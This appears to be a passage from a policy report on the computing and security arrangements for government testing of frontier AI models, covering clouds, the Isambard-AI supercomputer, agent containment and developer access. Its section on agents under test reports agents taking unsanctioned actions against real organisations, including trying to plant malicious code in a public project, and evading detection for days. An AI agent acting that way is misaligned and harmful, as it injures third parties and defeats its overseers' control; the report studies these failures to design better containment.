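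Providers offer several defences. AWS, for example, has run a separate European cloud since January 2026. Only staff in Europe operate it, and AWS says it could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. This should reduce the risks of staff access and withdrawal of service. It's less clear that it helps with legal demands, because Amazon still owns the European cloud and the US CLOUD Act covers subsidiaries.

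France goes further, with a security label, SecNumCloud, that requires protection from foreign law. Google's representative told the Assemblée nationale that Google can't qualify because it is an American company with American capital. Google instead supplies its technology to S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini.

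Richard reports that services with the label cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. If the same surcharge applied to accelerators, renting sixteen H100s for a month would cost around $39,500 to $44,200 instead of $31,600. An evaluator could probably afford this if it used such a service only for its most sensitive work.

### The provider's own staff

A cloud provider's staff repair the machines and update the software, and a worker with enough access could copy a customer's data or help someone else do it. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how its signing key was stolen, including that an insider took it while it was being created. Microsoft didn't establish that this had happened. The case shows that a provider may still not know, long after a theft, whether one of its own staff was responsible.

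The standard defence against access by a cloud provider's staff is to design systems so that they can't read customers' data even while maintaining the machines. AWS told the Assemblée nationale that its Nitro security hardware prevents any AWS operator from reaching customer data. Outside tests of that design would be more convincing than AWS's own statement. Providers can also record what staff do, require two people to approve unusual access, and let the customer refuse a request for access.

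### Providers with a stake in the result

Google rents out computing, builds its own frontier models and has invested in Anthropic. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and both sell access to those developers' models. AISI's research platform runs on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon provides computing to a government body whose findings could hurt Anthropic.

What such a provider could learn depends on which service the evaluator uses. For ordinary rented computing, Heim and colleagues say that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. From this, a provider can probably distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and work out how much computing a job used. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell whether the customer ran a particular evaluation.

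Even basic usage data might be revealing. If an evaluator's use of accelerators jumped tenfold a week before a model's release, a cloud provider that had invested in the developer could guess that a test was under way, though probably not how it was going.

An evaluator exposes much more if it uses the provider's hosted models. When it tests Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, or OpenAI's through Microsoft's, the questions must be readable on the machines that run the model. Contracts and internal controls may stop the provider from saving or reading them, but the evaluator can't see whether they do.

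There are a few things that a provider with a bad motive could do:

- pass test questions to its own model developers, or to a company it has invested in
- read draft findings about a competitor
- slow down or interrupt a test that was going badly
- raise prices or find reasons to refuse capacity

These are all possibilities, but none of the evidence in this section shows a cloud company doing any of them to a government evaluator, which is why the conflict of interest comes last in the ranking. Providers also have strong reasons not to, since one caught spying on a government customer would put much of its public-sector business at risk. That could easily cost it more than a bad test result for one of its investments. De Bilbao said that Microsoft promises in its contracts not to take information from public-sector customers' data for commercial purposes.

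The conflict of interest also matters less for a closed-weight model, because the developer often receives the questions itself. If AISI already sends its biology questions to Anthropic, Amazon has little reason to steal them for Anthropic. The conflict is more worrying when an evaluator uses a cloud that belongs to a developer, or to its investor, to test a rival's model or to compare that developer's models with others. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a provider with no stake in the models under test, at least for storing answer keys and findings, but in many cases that rules out the three largest clouds.

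### Has any government test material leaked?

The cases above involve emails, bank records and one prosecutor's account, not a government's AI tests. They don't show whether such tests have ever leaked through a cloud provider. Public reporting might not show it either, so the lack of a known leak isn't much reassurance to an evaluator. The Atlantic Council notes that cloud companies still don't fully disclose flaws that they can fix without the customer's help. In early 2025, the US government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the Microsoft case. Stolen test questions would also be easy to use without anyone noticing.

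### Encryption and its limits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cloud providers routinely encrypt stored files, but a provider that also keeps the key can read them, as can its staff or a thief who gets deep enough into its systems. A customer can instead keep the key in its own building or with another company. The provider then can't read the files it stores, and a warrant served on it would produce only scrambled data.

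Encrypting data before uploading it works very well for an archive. An evaluator can store old transcripts and unused questions this way and download them when it needs them.

Encryption protects data much less well during a test. Accelerators can't compute on a large model's encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the machine has to decrypt the weights and the test questions first. Both are then readable in the memory of a computer that the provider controls. Richard reports that ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, considers encryption insufficient protection against foreign legal demands, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud as well.

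Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts whatever leaves it, using keys that stay inside the chip. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator uploads its questions in encrypted form and asks to run a particular program in the protected area.
2. The chip measures the program and produces a signed statement of what it has loaded.
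3. The evaluator checks the signature and confirms that the program is the right one.
4. Only then does it send the key, which the program uses to unlock the questions inside the protected area.
5. The program encrypts the results before they leave.

If everything works, the provider supplies the machine and the electricity but can't read the test. This would protect against dishonest staff, curious owners and some legal demands, which all depend on the provider being able to see the data. It wouldn't help if the evaluator set its own permissions wrongly, and it can't stop a provider from ending the service.

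Researchers have also found ways around confidential computing. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects, such as the time an operation takes, and others involve physical access to the machine. Physical attacks are a problem here because the cloud provider has that access and is one of the parties the technique is supposed to keep out. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's maker, because the whole arrangement relies on the maker's signature. Confidential computing makes spying harder and more expensive, but it isn't strong enough to be the only protection for weapons material.

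Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they hoped further research would let customers use confidential computing to prove which evaluation they ran without revealing sensitive data.

### The case for using the cloud anyway

Governments have put far more sensitive material than AI test questions on commercial clouds. US intelligence agencies have used a separate Amazon region, a group of data centres run as a unit, for top-secret data since 2014. In a government-only region, the provider admits only approved customers, uses staff with security clearance and keeps the machines apart from its public service. Microsoft and Google also sell completely disconnected systems that include AI models. Google's representative told the Assemblée nationale that these systems were popular in defence and finance.

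A sealed region deals with several of the risks. Strangers on the internet can't reach a badly configured folder, only other government users share the hardware, and a key stolen from the provider's public cloud shouldn't work. But the evaluator still depends on the provider's hardware and updates, and if the provider is American-owned, a foreign government may worry about US law.

The providers argue more broadly that a small agency would handle security worse on its own. AWS said at the French hearing that it had blocked more than 300 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2025, and that the 80% of organisations' computing still outside the cloud is often less secure. It also said that in the hours after Russia's invasion in February 2022, it helped Ukraine's government secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 public authorities, so that the data no longer depended on data centres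 vulnerable to bombing.

The figure for blocked attacks mostly reflects AWS's size and doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. The argument is still a good one, because an AI institute with a small security team can't watch its systems around the clock as a giant company can, and is more likely to leave a known flaw unfixed for months. The Microsoft intrusion partly supports both sides. A single stolen key exposed 22 organisations, which couldn't have happened if each had run its own email. But the State Department, the customer that noticed the intrusion, had the staff to write its own alert. A small agency running its own server might have missed a similar intruder for much longer.

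A large cloud probably has fewer everyday failures than a small agency would, but a greater chance of a single failure that affects many customers at once. Which is worse depends on the material. ANSSI similarly argues that French public data is not all equally interesting to foreign powers and doesn't all need the same protection. An evaluator can run ordinary software tasks and public benchmarks on any competent cloud. It can also store answer keys and old transcripts there if it encrypts them first and holds the encryption key. Weapons-related tests and unreleased weights justify a sealed region or a government-controlled machine.

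A sealed region, like any sealed facility, is useful mainly for testing open-weight models, unless a developer agrees to put a copy of its closed-weight model inside.

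## Would a public supercomputer be safer, and can it run the same tests?

Isambard-AI is the UK's obvious candidate for a government-controlled machine, but like other research supercomputers, it was built for outsiders to use. It opened to academia and industry after its launch in July 2025, and later to start-ups, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university reports thousands of users on hundreds of projects across the whole AI Research Resource. An intruder can get a foothold through any one of their accounts.

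### The break-ins of May 2020

On 11 May 2020 the operators of ARCHER, a machine in Edinburgh that was then the UK's national research supercomputer, shut out all its users. They had found an intrusion on its login nodes, the computers through which people reach the rest of the system. The problem also affected centres outside the UK. Several in Switzerland and Germany, including those in Stuttgart and Jülich, took supercomputers offline the same week.

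The intruders exploited the fact that many researchers have accounts at several centres and log in with an SSH key, a file that proves who they are to a remote computer. A key could stay valid for years. Someone who stole a key at one university could therefore log in elsewhere as a legitimate user and steal more keys to use at other centres. The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, reported attackers hopping between sites with stolen SSH credentials. In one group of cases, the attackers were mining cryptocurrency.

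The cryptocurrency mining suggests that at least some of the intruders wanted processor time rather than research data. This should reassure an evaluator only slightly, because intruders with that much control could probably have read files too. Even if an intrusion exposes no data, an evaluator can lose access to the machine for days while the operators investigate.

### What public ownership changes

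Public ownership deals well with a few of the cloud's risks and hardly affects the others.

| Risk on a commercial cloud | Does a public machine remove it? | Isambard-AI as an example |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has a stake in the result | Largely | A university runs the machine and sells no frontier models |
| Foreign legal demands | Partly | Test files can stay on storage in Bristol, but login and security services run in a public cloud |
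| Losing the service | Partly | UK bodies decide who gets access, but logging in depends on outside companies |
| Break-ins at the operator | No | A well-known national machine attracts attackers |
| Mistakes by the customer | No | Users can still give the wrong people access |
| Other customers on the same machine | No | Many unrelated projects share the network and storage |
| The operator's own staff | No | Administrators work for the university instead of a cloud company |

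The risk from customers' own mistakes is easy to underestimate. When AISI tested its own cloud platform, it found a previously unnoticed wrong setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Supercomputer users can also set permissions wrongly. If a researcher leaves a folder of test questions readable by every account, strangers can read them, whether the machine is public or commercial.

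A public supercomputer would also still carry the risks of imported technology. Isambard-AI's chips come from Nvidia and the machine from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), both American companies. Bristol has built much of the software from open-source parts, so it can inspect them and replace a supplier more easily, but it can't do the same with the chips or the low-level software inside them. If a US court demanded test data, the suppliers would probably have little to hand over, since they don't hold the files on a computer they have sold. But a flaw in the hardware or in an update would affect a public machine just as it would a cloud.

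### How people get into Isambard-AI

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the machine had to withstand state-sponsored hackers and corporate espionage. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the security system that the Bristol team then built. The system follows an approach called zero trust, in which each service does its own checks of identity and permission, even for users and programs already inside the network.

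To connect, a researcher runs a small program on a laptop. The program opens a login page, where the researcher signs in through their university. The system then looks up the researcher's projects and signs a short-lived certificate. This certificate lets the researcher connect to a login node through a jump host, a stripped-down computer that only relays connections.

This would make the 2020 method much harder to repeat. A stolen certificate soon expires, and getting a new one means signing in again. Someone who leaves a university loses access when the university closes their account. Each person also has a separate username for every project, so breaking into one of their projects doesn't automatically give access to the others.

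Administrators use different accounts, a separate network and physical security keys. The team planned for about 20 administrators, and none has a master account. NCC Group, a security company, watches the logs around the clock. People outside the Isambard team can also operate a kill switch, which cuts off one user or, in an extreme case, everyone.

A government evaluator that moved to Isambard, in Bristol, to avoid commercial clouds would still depend on one to log in. Isambard's login page and the service that issues certificates run in a public cloud, as does its security monitoring, in a separate account. Cloudflare, an American company, shields the web pages from attack. AISI's staff can't sign in through the academic system because AISI isn't a member, so they and other outsiders use a cloud company's identity service.

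That dependence is a greater risk to keeping the service running than to secrecy. An evaluator's SSH traffic goes through the jump host in Bristol, while its web notebook traffic passes through the cloud part of the system. A legal demand to the cloud company might therefore produce login records and security logs, but it shouldn't produce test questions stored on the supercomputer. If the cloud company withdrew its service, jobs already running would presumably continue, but nobody could get a new certificate.

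### What the design has proved, and what data it can hold

By November 2024 the login system was in use on Isambard-AI's first phase, which had 168 of the eventual 5,448 accelerators. At a workshop that September, 45 trainees logged in and ran notebooks at the same time. This is good evidence that ordinary researchers can use the system, but Alam and colleagues don't report any test of whether it would stop a capable attacker.

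McIntosh-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the team was still working on encryption inside the supercomputer and on separating groups of users across the whole system. Cloud companies usually separate customers with virtual machines, but Isambard-AI's jobs run directly on the hardware to get its full speed. HPE's software then offered what the researchers called "soft" separation, with stronger isolation still to come. Some of the machine's individual computers, called nodes, have their own 3.84-terabyte drives for small or sensitive jobs. One of these drives could hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model without using the shared storage.

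The UK government has three security classifications: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Most government work is OFFICIAL, including some that is fairly sensitive. Alam and colleagues say that only OFFICIAL applies to the Isambard machines, because they are a national research resource. The team designed for that level, but when they wrote, the machines had not yet been independently assessed against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. The University of Bristol's later account of the software doesn't mention a result.

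So an evaluator can't put SECRET material on Isambard-AI, and a weapons-test rubric that draws on SECRET intelligence has to be kept elsewhere. A privately run computer can be approved for much more sensitive material than a publicly funded one. Amazon, for example, holds top-secret data in a sealed cloud region it runs for American intelligence agencies.

### FRIDGE: a protected area inside a shared machine

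The FRIDGE project is trying to make parts of the UK's AI supercomputers suitable for sensitive data. The Alan Turing Institute leads it, with University College London and the universities of Cambridge and Bristol. DARE UK, a programme for research on sensitive data, supports FRIDGE as an early adopter of the programme's standards.

FRIDGE builds on trusted research environments, which are workspaces where approved researchers analyse material such as patient records. These workspaces restrict what can leave, but they often lack the computing power to train or run a large AI model. With FRIDGE, a researcher stays in the workspace and sends a job to a protected area on a supercomputer. The job runs there, apart from other users' work, and the results go back to the workspace.

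The FRIDGE team has a working prototype that can process jobs on a supercomputer and return the results safely. DARE UK's undated progress report says the team was validating the design of the protected area on Dawn, the Cambridge machine. The next steps were to finish the design, deploy it on Dawn and validate it further on Isambard-AI. The team has therefore shown that the basic arrangement works, but not yet that an evaluator could rely on it for a sensitive test.

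FRIDGE aims to meet NHS standards and SATRE, a British specification for trusted research environments. DARE UK doesn't mention approval for any government security classification. Standards for patient data may not be enough to protect a weapons test from a foreign intelligence service.

The arrangement would still suit an evaluator well, because it could keep answer keys, rubrics and draft findings in its own workspace and send the supercomputer only the prompts that the model has to read. But trusted research environments mainly guard against mistakes and misconduct by vetted people. An AI agent that looks for unexpected routes to its goal is a different problem, and DARE UK reports no tests with one.

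### Four problems with fit

Even if a supercomputer were perfectly secure, an evaluator couldn't move its cloud setup there unchanged. Isambard-AI is more like a cloud to use than older supercomputers are, with web notebooks and support for containers, but it still differs from a cloud in four ways that cause problems.

A cloud customer can start a machine and keep it for as long as they pay for it. Supercomputer users normally request a number of nodes for a fixed time and wait in a queue. Isambard-AI manages its queue with Slurm, a program commonly used for this, and many centres limit each job to a day or so.

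Long agent tests don't fit easily into these slots. Suppose an attempt uses 100 million tokens, of which 1% are output. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes about five and a half hours to write that million tokens. Reading the history and running commands take more time, and a slow network scan can add hours. If the job ends before the test does, the evaluator can load the model again later, but the simulated network has to be exactly as the agent left it, so the network has to run somewhere that doesn't shut down with the job.

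Waiting also wastes accelerators. If an agent runs a ten-minute scan while sixteen accelerators are reserved for its next request, about 2.7 accelerator-hours go unused. Running many attempts at once avoids most of this waste, because some agents use the model while others wait.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues also planned for reservations with set start and stop times, which would suit a scheduled test. The queue probably matters less than it seems, because the most urgent tests come just before a company releases a closed-weight model, and an evaluator doesn't need its own accelerators for those tests.

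The main processors on Isambard-AI's compute nodes are Arm chips, while most business servers and cloud machines use x86 chips. Arm chips can't directly run programs built for x86. Open-source AI software mostly supports Arm, and the University of Bristol lists both vLLM and PyTorch, the usual toolkit for training models, among the tools on the machine.

Sandboxes are harder to move to Arm. A cyber range may contain dozens of programs built for x86, some old and some without source code. An evaluator can rebuild some for Arm and run others through an emulator, which translates the instructions but can be very slow. Rebuilding may also change the test, because attack code that exploits a memory error often depends on the type of processor. If a model then fails on the Arm version, the evaluator can't be sure whether the model is weaker or the task is harder.

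Dawn's main processors are x86, so ordinary sandboxes should run more easily there. But its roughly 1,000 accelerators are Intel GPUs, so software written only for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it can run on them.

**Administrator rights.** Docker, the most common container software, usually relies on a background program with full control of the computer. Virtual machines need access to special processor functions, and a cyber range also has to create its own networks. On a rented machine, the evaluator is the administrator and can set all this up. Ordinary supercomputer users don't have administrator rights, because full control of a shared node could expose other people's work.

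Some container software works without these rights and is fine for many coding tasks. It is less suited to a test that needs several virtual machines and a realistic company network. Isambard-AI's design lets a group of users have its own administrator with limited powers, but an evaluator would have to agree with Bristol on what those powers include.

**Outside connections.** An agent test needs a connection to the model at every step. Messages have to go out if the model is closed-weight, and come in if the model runs on Isambard-AI and the sandbox is elsewhere. Isambard-AI already lets users reach web services on its compute nodes through secure tunnels that check each user's identity, and an evaluator might be able to use these for a model server. Supercomputer operators often restrict outgoing traffic, so an agent test that downloads software or calls an outside grader would need special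 arrangements.

All four problems become smaller if the evaluator runs the model and the sandbox on separate machines. The supercomputer runs the model, and ordinary x86 machines under the evaluator's control run Inspect and the cyber range. Inspect already works this way. The evaluator has to protect the connection between the supercomputer and the x86 machines, but if the x86 machines are also on a government site, the whole test can stay off commercial clouds.

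### Which jobs suit which machine?

| Computing job | Isambard-AI | Commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed-weight model | Poor fit: the test needs no accelerators | Good fit: ordinary machines, x86 sandboxes and easy connections |
| Running an open-weight model | Good fit for large, planned tests, with agents' sandboxes elsewhere | Good fit for urgent tests, or for keeping everything in one place |
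| White-box research and retraining | Best fit, especially for large jobs | Works, but long runs on many accelerators are expensive |

Like scientific simulations, white-box research and retraining suit a supercomputer because they can wait in a queue, save their progress and use many closely connected accelerators, and because they often need no sandbox. The full retraining example, which needed at least 167 accelerators, would take 42 of Isambard-AI's four-chip nodes, or about 3% of the machine. The main storage system holds about 20 petabytes, enough for roughly 24,000 of the million-token transcripts with saved internal activity, but all projects share that space.

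Retrained weights can be more dangerous than the originals, and in late 2024 Isambard-AI still lacked some of the encryption and separation that would make them safer on a shared machine. An evaluator could use Isambard-AI now for work on less dangerous models, and wait for protections like FRIDGE's, or stronger ones, before working on more dangerous models there.

### Agents under test are a risk to the host

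So far the danger has come from people who want access to the test. An AI agent with hacking skills can also endanger everyone else, and the evaluator has to contain it whatever machine it runs on.

In its August 2026 report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

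A supercomputer wouldn't have prevented this. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and hadn't reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake.

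Monitoring was the other weakness. The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume after changes made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. It called this the first phase and said there was more work to do. The August report had already explained the reasoning behind the changes, which was that staff should have to justify internet access each time and should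 limit in advance what an agent can do if it goes beyond its task.

### What official guidance now asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests in which an agent can run code or reach tools and networks, and tests that turn off a model's safeguards. The directorate advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse each permission, give it as few permissions as possible, use short-lived credentials that they can quickly cancel, and practise the emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits AISI's experience well.

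American advice is similar. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend blocking all network destinations except those on a short approved list and, where possible, using each machine for only one test. They also advise testers to pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

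Developers also set conditions for outside testers. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic began requiring safety practices from outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards. According to Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, these include isolated computers with no internet access by default, a security check before each test and monitoring throughout. A public evaluator would presumably have to meet these conditions on either a supercomputer or a cloud.

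OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company contains agents on its own machines. OpenAI puts the agents in sandboxes, runs the sandboxes inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold. Evaluators could copy these layers fairly easily on machines they control, but they could not cut off a whole national supercomputer, because thousands of other people need it.

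### Containing an agent on a shared or rented machine

On a shared supercomputer, an agent that got out of its sandbox could find other people's data and, potentially, thousands of accelerators. The evaluator would need the operator's help with several things:

- nodes that nobody else uses during the test, with their own storage and a network that can't reach other projects
- credentials that don't let the agent submit new jobs
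- a way to stop the agent's jobs and connections immediately without shutting down everyone else
- a way to keep the nodes unchanged after an incident until investigators have copied the evidence
- a full clean-up before the next user gets the nodes

Isambard-AI's published kill switch blocks people's connections to the machine, but a job that is already running may carry on after its owner loses access. The operator would also have to cancel the job and cut its outside connections. NCC Group's monitoring helps, but it uses only a limited set of logs that the university agreed to share. AISI's experience suggests that general monitoring of this kind may detect a misbehaving agent late.

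Running the sandbox somewhere else reduces the danger considerably. The model on the supercomputer then only receives and returns text, while its commands run on separate machines that hold nobody else's work. This also keeps the agent away from its own weights. The evaluator still has to secure the link between the two systems, so that commands in the sandbox can use it only to reach the model.

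A rented cloud makes much of this easier. An evaluator can create a separate account with no route to the internet, build a new network for each test and delete it afterwards. It can also copy a virtual machine's state for investigators in minutes, and shut everything down without needing a university's permission. The evaluator should tell the provider before testing, because a test that goes wrong can look like a customer attacking someone.

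A rented cloud network is isolated only if the evaluator sets it up that way, though, and one mistaken change can open it. For hacking tests, a cloud account with strict limits and live monitoring is probably safer today than an ordinary project on a shared supercomputer. A dedicated, properly isolated part of the supercomputer could be as safe or safer, but neither Alam and colleagues nor DARE UK describes a trial of one with hacking agents.

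## Does a government need its own computers if the developer keeps the model?

Even a properly isolated part of Isambard-AI could not run frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies keep the models' weights to themselves. This is the best argument against buying accelerators for government tests. AISI's most urgent tests involve closed-weight models around the time of their release. If the developer refuses access, AISI can't run those tests, however many chips it owns. So a government might do better to spend its money on test designers, tokens and the people who negotiate access.

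Concern about whether developers would let AISI test their models arose soon after it was founded. In May 2024, Research Professional News reported that a committee of MPs had "major concern" that AISI couldn't get access to developers' future models. Access later improved a lot. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister saying in a Lords debate on 16 June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. But AISI relies on voluntary agreements, and "access" can mean anything from an ordinary account to a full view of the model's internal workings.

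### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access. They believe these match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term exactly.

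**Access Level 1** lets the evaluator send text to the model and read its answers and the reasoning it writes before answering. The developer also provides a helpful-only version of the model, copies saved at different points in training, and a way to switch off the filters. It shares the model's standing instructions and some broad facts about its training data and safeguards. The evaluator gets at least 20 working days.

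**Access Level 2** adds retraining on the evaluator's own examples, control over how the model picks each token, and the safety filters' responses. It also includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token.

**Access Level 3** adds a full view of the model's internal activity and the ability to change it. The evaluator can define a goal and retrain the model towards it, inspect the filters directly, and read the developer's complete internal test reports. The evaluator also gets more than 20 working days.

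The proposal is about what evaluators may do, so the last two columns of this table are an inference from where the weights are.

| Level | Who supplies the computing | Who can see the test material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer runs the model; the evaluator runs the sandbox and scoring | The developer's servers receive every question, but answer keys can stay with the evaluator |
| 2 | The developer runs the model and the retraining | The developer's servers also receive the retraining examples |
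| 3 | The developer, unless it hands over the weights | The developer's servers probably also hold the evaluator's analysis programs; if the weights move to a government machine, the material can stay there |

More access can therefore require an evaluator to reveal more secrets to the developer. To test what a model could do after training on weapons material, the evaluator has to upload that material. At Level 3, it's also easier to run the analysis on the developer's computers because there is so much data to move. In the earlier 60-layer example, a million tokens produced 840 gigabytes of internal activity, which would take nearly two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

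Deeper access can save computing, though. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a one-word answer that reveals dangerous knowledge. An evaluator that sees only answers must ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator that also sees log-probabilities can read the 1% from a single run. This works less well for long agent tasks, because an agent can reach the same result by thousands of different routes.

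A shorter deadline also means running more of the test at once. The earlier 100-billion-token test needs about 41,000 tokens a second, day and night, if it is spread over four weeks (20 working days), and about 165,000 if it is done in one week. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A government that wants bigger tests of closed-weight models mostly has to bargain for more of the developer's capacity.

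Charnock and colleagues think that companies could offer Level 2 now, and parts of it already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. But when the paper came out in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed-weight model. Level 3 would suit a government supercomputer best, if developers agreed to move the weights. Developers have good reasons to refuse, since even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and white-box access might help someone reconstruct some of its weights.

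### The developer's service, with or without logs

Once a model is on general sale, an evaluator can test it through the ordinary service, with no special agreement. If the evaluator uses an account that the developer doesn't recognise, it gets whatever other customers get, so the developer can't prepare a special version for the test.

The ordinary service is poorly suited to measuring dangerous capabilities. The filters and refusals stay on, so a low score may show only that they worked. Limits on how fast a customer can send requests may also keep testers from repeating runs enough times to get a reliable result. Testing also can't start until the public can use the model.

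With a **private service without logging**, the developer gives the evaluator a separate connection and promises not to save what passes through it. There should then be no stored copy for a thief to steal, a court to demand or an employee to read later, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep the promise.

AISI wants this guarantee, but developers have reason to resist it because logs help them notice when someone misuses a model, and an evaluator may be using a version with its safeguards off. That concern has been stronger since July 2026, when AISI took up to three days to notice its own agents misbehaving. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep the only full log and show the developer the relevant part after an incident. This would protect most of the questions, but the developer would have to rely on the evaluator's monitoring.

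### Embedded evaluation and the September pledges

Evaluators who work inside the company can check more for themselves. They may be able to confirm which version of the model they are testing, talk to the engineers and read documents that the company won't send out. This arrangement is the subject of an EU AI Office workshop.

Other industries already have ways to control such visits. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading documents on site, escorts, and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive information to only part of the visiting team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

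Working on the developer's premises doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence. An embedded evaluator who receives a prepared account and a list of approved files might know little more than one who works over the internet. Brundage and colleagues rank audits at four levels of assurance, by how little the auditors have to take on trust, and describe the top two as not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

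On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first proposal was that companies accept embedded third-party evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

A promise to let evaluators in doesn't settle what computing they will have. The companies and evaluators would still need to agree on several things:

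- how many accelerators the evaluators can use, and whether the company can take them back when it is busy
- who sets the token budget for each attempt
- whether evaluators can bring their own grading model and answer keys on machines the company can't read
- who keeps the transcripts, and whether the company must approve what leaves the building
- whether a foreign government's staff can take part

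The first of these could be a problem even at a generous company. Evaluators want the most computing just before a release, when the company's own staff are also testing the model and preparing to serve it to customers. A fixed reservation would help evaluators more than a general promise of enough computing.

### A machine that keeps both sides' secrets

In principle, a government and a developer could use a protected joint machine to run a closed-weight model on secret questions without either side seeing the other's material. This would extend confidential computing, the use of encrypted memory described earlier for rented machines, to two parties.

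The developer would upload encrypted weights, and the evaluator would upload encrypted questions. Both would check the test program before releasing their decryption keys, and the program would output only the results they had agreed on in advance.

The government, the developer, a cloud company or a neutral body could own such a machine. Ownership still matters, because whoever controls the building is best placed to attack the chips physically. A developer might therefore distrust a machine in a government data centre, and a government might distrust one at the developer's. Both might accept a public supercomputer as neutral, but only if it had suitable chips and strong enough physical security.

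The design suits a fixed set of questions better than an agent test, because an agent test requires either fitting the whole sandbox inside the protected area or passing text across the boundary at every step. The evaluator also needs transcripts to find out why a model failed, but the more material it can take out, the more it learns about the developer's model.

Charnock and colleagues say that these tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations, and easier to operate, before evaluators can rely on them at scale. They report that secure enclaves, the protected areas that such a machine would use, have a practical limit because everyone involved has to be online at the same time. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to pilot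 the methods that their top two assurance levels would need. For now, a government shouldn't buy a machine on the assumption that developers will soon put encrypted frontier models on it.

### What happened in September 2026

All four arrangements depend on the developer's consent, and sometimes on its government's too. US export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to its newest models earlier in 2026, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. In June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved.

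AISI itself lost access to at least one model in September. Named people and companies have confirmed the following:

- Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Enikos, a Greek news site, in *ΗΠΑ*, adds that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.
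- Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes from his letter.
- On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

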